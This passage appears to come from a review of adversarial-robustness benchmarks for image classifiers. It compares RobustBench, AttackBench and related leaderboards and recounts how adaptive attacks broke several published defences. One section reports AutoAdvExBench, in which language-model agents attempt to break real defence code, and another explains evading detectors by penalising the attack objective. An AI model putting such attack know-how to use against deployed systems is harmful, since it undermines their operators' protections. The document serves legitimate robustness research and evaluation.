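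A permanent leaderboard also lets researchers keep adjusting a defence until it does well under AutoAttack, even if it becomes no more robust to other attacks. Croce and colleagues invite people to attack the listed models partly to prevent this. A study published once is harder to optimise for, but its results soon become dated.

#### The best model and the cause of its success

RobustBench ranks finished models whose designers didn't all have the same goal. HYDRA, a compressed WideResNet-28-10 trained with extra data, has the same 57.14% robust accuracy as a much larger WideResNet-70-16 trained without extra data. Another entry, designed for fast adversarial training, reaches 43.21% with the small PreActResNet-18. It scores less than a point below the PGD-trained Wide ResNet-34-10, a much larger network, and may be the more impressive result for someone with little computing power.

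RobustART and ARES-Bench study the causes of robustness, which requires many comparable networks, including some that nobody would choose to use. It also requires choosing a fair training recipe. RobustBench avoids this choice by accepting whatever recipe the entrant used, but it is then hard to tell from its ranking which part of the recipe helped.

### AttackBench

Cinà and colleagues' AttackBench, introduced in 2024, ranks attacks instead of defences. It runs them on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models and limits how many times each attack may run the model forwards or backwards, so that no attack looks better just because its designers gave it more computation. The study compared more than 100 attack implementations in over 800 configurations.

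AttackBench looks for the smallest change that fools the model on each image. It combines the best results from all the attacks into a reference curve, then scores each attack by how close its own curve comes to that reference. In an invented example with three images, two attacks find these changes:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.037 |
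| Attack B | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.030 |
| Best of both | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.027 |

Attack B is better overall, although A does better on the first image. The area under an accuracy curve equals the average smallest change that fools the model, and B's average is closer to the one obtained by taking the better result on each image. A budget of 0.03 doesn't separate the two attacks, because both fool the model on the first two images.

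The reference is only as good as the attacks that produced it. If every attack misses the same adversarial example, none loses points for it. A better attack can also lower the scores of all the older ones, because it moves the reference curve.

Cinà and colleagues found that only a few attacks clearly outperform the rest, and that faulty code prevents many attacks from finding better solutions or even running. The second finding supports Carlini's advice to compare a new implementation with existing ones, and suggests that DEEPSEC's weak version of FGSM was not an isolated case.

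### Which benchmark to use

RobustBench is the best place to start when choosing a model. Its most useful column gives each model's lowest accuracy under any known test. Clean accuracy matters too, because most pictures in ordinary use have not been attacked, and VanillaBench shows how much of it a robust model gives up. For ImageNet, the models released with ARES-Bench are also worth considering, and they include strong networks of several sizes. Users who expect changes larger or smaller than the standard budget should retest the shortlisted models at the budget they expect.

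Someone with a new attack should try it on many models from RobustBench's model zoo, not just the PGD-trained one. These should include different architectures and some models that AutoAttack has flagged as potentially unreliable. AttackBench is better for showing that the new attack beats older ones with the same amount of computation. RealSafe's code is useful for attacks that can only query the model, since Square Attack is the only one of these that RobustBench uses.

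A new defence should be tested first against AutoAttack, then against an attack designed for that defence. If the defence is randomised or masks gradients, RealSafe's black-box attacks can help reveal weaknesses, but these attacks use fixed settings and are not enough on their own. DEEPSEC is unsuitable for evaluating defences. Carlini advises against using it until someone has checked the rest of its code, which nobody appears to have done.

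Small trial runs are useful for finding mistakes in the code, but not for estimating robustness. In the RobustBench tutorial, Croce and colleagues test a model on 50 images. Its accuracy is 58% under PGD and 52% under a shortened AutoAttack. The model's official score is higher, at 59.53%, even though the full AutoAttack is a stronger test. This can happen because the official score uses all 10,000 images, while a score from only 50 has a standard error of about seven points.

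ARES-Bench is the better starting point for studying the architecture of networks that will have adversarial training. RobustART remains useful for comparing networks without adversarial training under very small changes or different image-processing software. A researcher with enough computing power should test a new architecture by training it and its rivals with at least two good recipes.

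## What a high score says about attacks the benchmarks do not run

A RobustBench score covers known attacks on one fixed set of test images, within one perturbation budget. Someone attacking a deployed classifier may use a better method, change images in ways the budget doesn't cover, or target images unlike those in the test set. The score is a good guide to some of these cases and nearly useless for others.

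### Better attacks within the same budget

Testing new defences with AutoAttack has become an "unwritten rule", according to *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025). But AutoAttack runs the same steps on every model, and many defences have failed against attacks designed for them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty published defences that later work showed to be ineffective. Researchers often broke them in batches, including ten detectors in 2017, thirteen defences in 2020 and, in 2022, nine test-time defences, which adapt to each image as they classify it.

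"Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence from 2024, shows how far AutoAttack's score can be from a classifier's true robustness. The defence makes noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and feeds them all to one network. Small classifiers attached to different layers of the network each score every class, and a rule called CrossMax combines their scores. CrossMax first shifts the scores so that no single layer or class dominates, then keeps only the third-highest score for each class, so fooling one or two layers should achieve little.

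In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues trained the defence with its designers' code and attacked 100 test images with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + examples made on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
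| + gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + other settings and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and an adapted Auto-PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the largest single drop came from attacking a copy of the network that averages the layers' scores instead of using CrossMax, then testing the resulting images on the full defence. With CrossMax, each class's final score comes from one layer, and a small change to the image can switch which layer that is. This is probably why the gradient misleads attacks, much as it does in the k-winners-take-all network.

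Under AutoAttack, the defence looked more robust than TRADES, which scores 53.08% on RobustBench. The defence's actual robust accuracy is at most about 11%. RobustBench would have rejected it because it is randomised, but that doesn't protect someone who reads only the AutoAttack score in a paper.

A simple check would have exposed the problem. The tester retrains the network's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the original attack. The attack found that example only 60% of the time. The designers had also argued that attacks on their model produce recognisable pictures of the target class, as they do on many robust models, but Zhang and colleagues' results show that this can happen with fragile models too.

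Researchers who attack defences also make mistakes. The first version of one study had a bug that let changes to the images grow up to ten times the permitted size. The researchers now save the altered images and check them with a separate program, which seems a sensible rule for anyone who claims to have broken a defence.

Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, describes a worse case, Sabre, which processes each image before an adversarially trained network labels it. Its designers presented it at the same security conference as DEEPSEC and reported that attacks at 8/255 succeeded on only 11% of CIFAR-10 images, and that adaptive attacks did hardly any better than weak ones. The adaptive attacks they used were AutoAttack. As Carlini points out, an attack is adaptive only if someone designs it for the defence in question, and Croce and Hein had described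 AutoAttack as a complement to such attacks.

Sabre's test code used a substitute gradient for the processing step, although the true gradient was available and more useful. Removing the substitute lowered accuracy to 0%. The designers then released three revised versions, and Carlini broke each by changing one line. One version included a rounding step whose gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples. For the last version, Carlini reversed the direction of the attack's steps, which lowered accuracy to 4%, below random guessing.

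AutoAttack is also unreliable for defences that clean pictures with a diffusion model. DiffPure, for example, adds noise to a picture and then removes it, ideally along with the attacker's changes. Its designers reported 71.29% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a later test found 51.13%. *ADBM* (2024) lowered this to 45.83% by running PGD through the entire cleaning process and averaging over many random draws. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also found DiffPure weaker than claimed, and cites earlier cases in which AutoAttack's version for randomised models was less effective than the standard version.

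Some unusual defences hold up better against adaptive attacks. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and then reconstruct each picture. One masked its gradients and was vulnerable to adaptive attacks, but two that reconstruct realistic detail lost only a little accuracy under the same attacks.

Zhang and colleagues write that attacks have eventually broken all empirical defences except those based on adversarial training. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, notes that even TRADES, a form of adversarial training, can mask gradients with certain batch sizes, learning rates and loss weights. Still, for ordinary adversarially trained models, stronger attacks have usually lowered the robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack only slightly, so the order of these models on the leaderboard should mostly hold. A defence that adds noise, rounding, purification or an unusual way of combining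 scores needs testing with an attack designed for it before its score is good evidence of robustness.

### Can language models find the attacks?

Designing an attack for every new defence takes expert time. Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to test whether language models can do this work. They searched 612,495 papers for defences and selected 211 varied ones with public code, but could run only those from 46 papers. Most of the others failed because of outdated software or missing instructions. The benchmark contains 51 implementations from the 46 papers and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course.

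The language model receives the defence's code, 1,000 images and a budget, such as 8/255 for CIFAR-10. It can run programs and must return altered images. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half of its clean accuracy. The model works in four steps:

1. It gets the defended classifier to run.
2. It makes the classifier differentiable, so that it has a gradient to follow.
3. It runs FGSM to check that the gradient is useful.
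4. It extends FGSM to an attack with many steps.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first step for 31 of the 51 real implementations, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. Most failures therefore happened before any attack began. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report higher success rates in the later conference version.

| Attacker | Simplified defences broken | Real defences broken |
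|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

These results date from the first half of 2025. Language models have improved a lot since, so current ones would probably break more.

A failed attempt is weak evidence that a defence is robust. In the first version of the study, no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, mostly because the models kept calling functions that version didn't have. A successful attempt isn't conclusive evidence that a defence is weak, because Carlini and colleagues may have run some defences with poor settings. But the attempts cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, so designers have little excuse for not trying such attacks before they publish.

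### Other kinds of change

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 CIFAR-10 models with nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Three types use the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. The other six shift colours, move pixels slightly (StAdv), warp the image elastically, alter its JPEG-compressed form (two types), or limit the change by LPIPS, which compares images using a network's internal features.

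Some of the 180 attacks are much harder to resist than others, so Dai and colleagues compare each model with a specialist, a ResNet-18 trained against that exact attack:

competitiveness ratio = 100 × (model's accuracy under the attack) / (specialist's accuracy under the attack)

A model with 30% accuracy where the specialist has 60% gets a ratio of 50. The best average ratio over all attacks was 67.76, but the best worst-case ratio was 3.30. A specialist's accuracy can't exceed 100%, so even the model with that ratio labelled at most 3.3% of images correctly under its worst attack. Labelling every image "cat" would give 10% accuracy under every attack, and therefore a higher worst-case ratio than any of the 16 models.

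The averages are more encouraging. The top model had trained against all three norms at once, but the runner-up, which averaged 65.44, had trained only against ℓ2 changes of 0.5. Robustness to one norm therefore carries over to a fair number of other attacks, though not all. Attacks that move pixels were the hardest to resist. No model averaged more than 38.48 against elastic warping or 50.35 against StAdv.

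Some methods that raise a RobustBench score had little or no benefit in tests by Dai and colleagues. When they trained ResNets against LPIPS-limited changes, the two smaller networks generally did better than the two larger ones. Adding a million synthetic images raised the average ratio but not the worst-case ratio, and longer training raised the average but lowered the worst-case ratio.

#### How the leaderboard order changes

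OODRobustBench is better evidence about the leaderboard order because it covers 706 models, 187 of them from RobustBench and other published work. Li et al. tested each model with six attacks it had not trained against. For ℓ∞ models on CIFAR-10, these were an ℓ∞ attack with a larger budget of 12/255, an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.5, two LPIPS-limited attacks (PPGD and LPA), a colour attack and StAdv. They also ran the usual attack on other images, which the next part covers.

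The table shows robust accuracy for some of the CIFAR-10 models. The final rank uses the average of the two columns before the ranks.

| Model | Usual attack and images | Other images | Other attacks | Usual rank | Rank on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, 2023 | 70.7% | 44.4% | 35.8% | 1 | 2 |
| Mixture of two networks, 2023 | 69.5% | 43.3% | 46.7% | 2 | 1 |
| HAT, 2022 | 60.9% | 35.1% | 30.2% | 22 | 57 |
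| HE, 2020 | 53.8% | 32.4% | 46.2% | 70 | 3 |
| TRADES, 2019 | 52.6% | 31.6% | 26.5% | 76 | 99 |
| Fast adversarial training, 2020 | 43.3% | 25.3% | 24.8% | 111 | 112 |

The usual score predicts robustness to larger budgets and other norms well, with a linear fit across models explaining more than 70% of the variation in every case. It also predicted robustness to colour changes. But for CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ changes, it explained almost none of the variation in robustness to the LPA and StAdv attacks.

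HE, a variant of adversarial training, rose from 70th place to third because it did well under the unfamiliar attacks. HE may really be more robust than its earlier rank suggested, but the attacks used fixed settings, and a defence can also rise because it happens to weaken those particular attacks. Telling the two apart would require attacks designed against HE.

Training a model against other kinds of change can reverse its ranking against another model. An ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept 49.4% accuracy under the usual attack and averaged 19.1% under the four attacks with no norm limit. A ResNet-50 trained against LPIPS-limited changes, with an added penalty meant to help against unforeseen attacks, kept 29.4% under the usual attack and averaged 55.0% under the other four. The second comparison favors the ResNet-50 because two of the four attacks resemble those it trained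 on. The ResNet-50 also had lower clean accuracy, at 72.5% compared with 83.4% for the ResNet-18.

Neither benchmark includes patch attacks, in which the attacker can fill a small area of the picture with anything. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels covers less than 3% of a CIFAR image, but the attacker can change each of its 75 color values by the full range of 1. The ℓ2 length of the change can therefore reach √75, or about 8.7, which is over 17 times RobustBench's budget of 0.5. A high score at that budget gives no assurance against patches.

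Defences that rely on cleaning the image can fail completely against a different type of change. *TARO* (2026) tested two standard diffusion defences against DiffBreak, an attack that makes broad, smooth changes and limits them by perceptual similarity instead of a norm. Accuracy fell to 0.0% for both. Each trial used only 64 images, but the small sample is unlikely to explain an accuracy of zero.

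### Other images

Li et al. also ran the usual attacks on images that differ from the training data. For CIFAR-10, they used the 15 common corruptions at five strengths and four other datasets with the same classes. For ImageNet, they used the same corruptions and four other datasets, including ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. AutoAttack would have taken too long on 80 versions of the test data, so they used MM5, which is about 32 times as fast and gives similar results.

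Robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points for ℓ∞ models on CIFAR-10, 20 points for ℓ2 models on CIFAR-10 and 27 points on ImageNet. For the ℓ∞ models on CIFAR-10, the losses reached 30 points on foggy images, 32 on images with altered contrast and 38 on a collection of artistic renditions.

The best model in the table above keeps 63% of its robust accuracy on other images, and the worst keeps 58%. In percentage points, models with higher scores do lose more, as Li et al. stress. Between the best and worst models, each extra point of ordinary robust accuracy comes with about 0.7 points on other images but only 0.4 points under other attacks. Progress on the leaderboard therefore carries over better to new images than to attacks that change images in new ways.

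The ranking of models also stays fairly stable. For most types of shifted images, a linear fit explained over 90% of the variation between models. The relationship was weaker for noise, fog, contrast and artistic renditions, and most of the models that departed from it were high-scoring. HAT, for example, lost 46 points under one kind of noise, compared with an average loss of nine.

A small lead, however, may not hold on shifted images. The third-place model led the sixth-place model by 1.5 points in robust accuracy on the usual images (67.7% to 66.2%) but trailed it by 0.3 points on the shifted ones (42.4% to 42.7%).

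Li et al. extended the trend lines to a hypothetical model with 100% robust accuracy on ordinary test images. On shifted images, its robust accuracy would be 66% for ℓ∞ attacks and 71% for ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, and 43% on ImageNet. On foggy ImageNet images, raising ordinary robust accuracy by ten points would add only about one point. These ceilings assume that the trend continues far beyond any existing model, and a new training method could break it. They still give reason to doubt that raising the usual score is enough to make models robust on shifted images.

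High accuracy on corrupted images doesn't help against attackers either. CARD-Deck, the top entry on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 corruption leaderboard when Li et al. tested it, had 83.5% accuracy on distribution-shifted images but 0.5% once an attacker altered them.

### Are AutoAttack's changes too easy to detect?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that RobustBench's attacker is unrealistic. They say that pixel changes of 8/255 are so large that a simple detector catches nearly all of them, and that results on CIFAR-10's small images do not carry over to larger ones.

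They attacked ordinary WideResNet-28-10 networks with AutoAttack and five older attacks. For each attack, they trained a detector on the strength of the different frequencies in clean and altered pictures. One version of the detector sees only the picture. A second version also reads the network's internal features, so Lorenz and colleagues call it "white-box". They then measured the share of images on which the attack both fools the network and escapes detection:

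success under detection = attack success rate × share of altered images that the detector misses

An attack that fools the network on 90% of images and escapes the detector on 20% of those has a success rate of 18%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AutoAttack fooled the network on every image, but the picture-only detector caught every altered image that Lorenz and colleagues tested. DeepFool escaped it 53.3% of the time and the Carlini–Wagner attack 42.7%.

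The published results don't include false alarm rates, but these can be calculated from the other figures if each test used equal numbers of clean and altered images, as seems likely. On that assumption, the detector would wrongly flag 7.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images. The table shows results for ImageNet images shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels, with false alarm rates calculated the same way. Every attack in the table fooled the network on all the images.

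| Attack | Missed, picture only | False alarms, picture only | Missed, with features | False alarms, with features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 0.7% | 33% | 0.3% | 3% |
| AutoAttack, 4/255 | 17.0% | 46% | 0.3% | 7% |
| AutoAttack, 1/255 | 47.3% | 50% | 6.7% | 38% |
| DeepFool | 51.7% | 48% | 46.7% | 53% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 41.3% | 59% | 53.3% | 47% |

The detector that uses the network's features is impressive at 8/255 and 4/255. The detector that uses only the picture is much less useful, since it flags a third of clean pictures even at 8/255. Both detectors perform at about chance level against DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack.

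Lorenz and colleagues claim that other attacks outperform AutoAttack even at its best budget. Their figures support this for the detector that uses features, but not for the one that uses only the picture. At 1/255, AutoAttack evades the picture-only detector about as often as the other two attacks.

The comparison is also less relevant to RobustBench than it looks, because Lorenz and colleagues didn't test an adversarially trained network. Fooling an ordinary network takes only a tiny change, which is what DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack search for, while Auto-PGD can use the whole budget. Fooling an adversarially trained network usually takes much larger changes, which might be easy to detect whichever attack made them.

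In their tests on ImageNet pictures, the share of AutoAttack's examples that escaped the picture-only detector fell from 11.0% at 32 pixels across to 4.3% at 64 and 0.7% at 128. Detection results for small pictures therefore don't carry over to larger ones. The tests don't show whether the most robust training methods on CIFAR-10 are also the most robust on ImageNet.

The main reply is that an attacker who knows about the detector can try to fool it too. None of the attacks in the study did. A simple way is to subtract a penalty from the attack's objective:

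objective = classification loss − β × (amount by which the detector's response exceeds its threshold)

*Backdoor as Probe* (2026) tested such an attack on its own defence for CLIP, which includes a detector. On ImageNet, raising β from 0 to 0.1 lowered robust accuracy from 39.6% to 27.2%. At β = 1, accuracy rose again to 34.7%, because the attack put too much weight on avoiding detection. The defence still helped, since accuracy without it was only 0.3% under the same attack at β = 0.1. These results come from a different detector, so they can't show how well Lorenz and colleagues' detector would resist such an attack. But the ten detectors broken in 2017 are a good reason not to rely on one that nobody has attacked.

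Lorenz and colleagues are right that RobustBench gives no credit for rejecting a suspicious image, though a real system could do so. A fair test of such a system would report false alarms and let the attacker target the classifier and the detector together. *Beyond Accuracy* cites their criticism but still calls AutoAttack an important benchmark.

### Attackers outside the benchmark

Croce and colleagues intend RobustBench only to reflect the robustness of the models they consider as accurately as a reasonable amount of computation allows. A real attacker differs from the one in their test in two main ways.

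Attackers often have no reason to keep their changes to an image small. Someone trying to get a banned picture past an automatic filter can crop it, tint it or cover part of it with text, as long as viewers can still tell what it shows. All of these changes can exceed an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and the results for colour changes, warping and StAdv suggest that a model's score is a poor guide to how well it withstands some of them.

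The attacker also often can't see the model, which can make an attack much harder, as RealSafe's transfer tests showed. A service loses much of this protection if it returns the model's output probabilities. NES, an attack that needs only those probabilities, reduced RealSafe's undefended CIFAR-10 network to 0% accuracy.

Defenders can alter a model's output scores to steer query-based attacks in the wrong direction, but attackers can adapt. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) examines one such defence, AAA-sine. An attacker without access to the model's weights cut the defended model's accuracy from 61.7% to 41.5% by switching between lowering and raising the score whenever progress stopped.

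None of these tests covers a complete product, which might also limit queries or send doubtful images to a person. Carlini and colleagues make a similar point about AutoAdvExBench, noting that research code is usually messier but much smaller than production code, and that attacks on image classifiers differ from most exploits used against computer systems.

There is still a good argument for testing small changes. If an attacker can make every change within the budget and others besides, then

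robust accuracy against that attacker ≤ robust accuracy within the budget ≤ benchmark score

A model that scores 40% can't be more than 40% robust on the same images against an attacker who can make the small changes the benchmark tests and others too. A high score is therefore necessary for robustness against this attacker, but not sufficient. Small changes are also practical to test because they rarely alter the true label, whereas nobody has precisely defined the full set of changes that wouldn't fool a person.

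The argument does not apply to attackers who can't make all the changes within the budget. Someone who sticks a label on a road sign can't set each pixel of the camera's picture, and someone with 100 queries can't run AutoAttack. A low score may exaggerate the danger from either attacker. A high score doesn't rule it out, because the label on the sign can be far outside the budget. To estimate that danger, a tester has to simulate an attacker with the same access and the same means of changing the picture as the real one.
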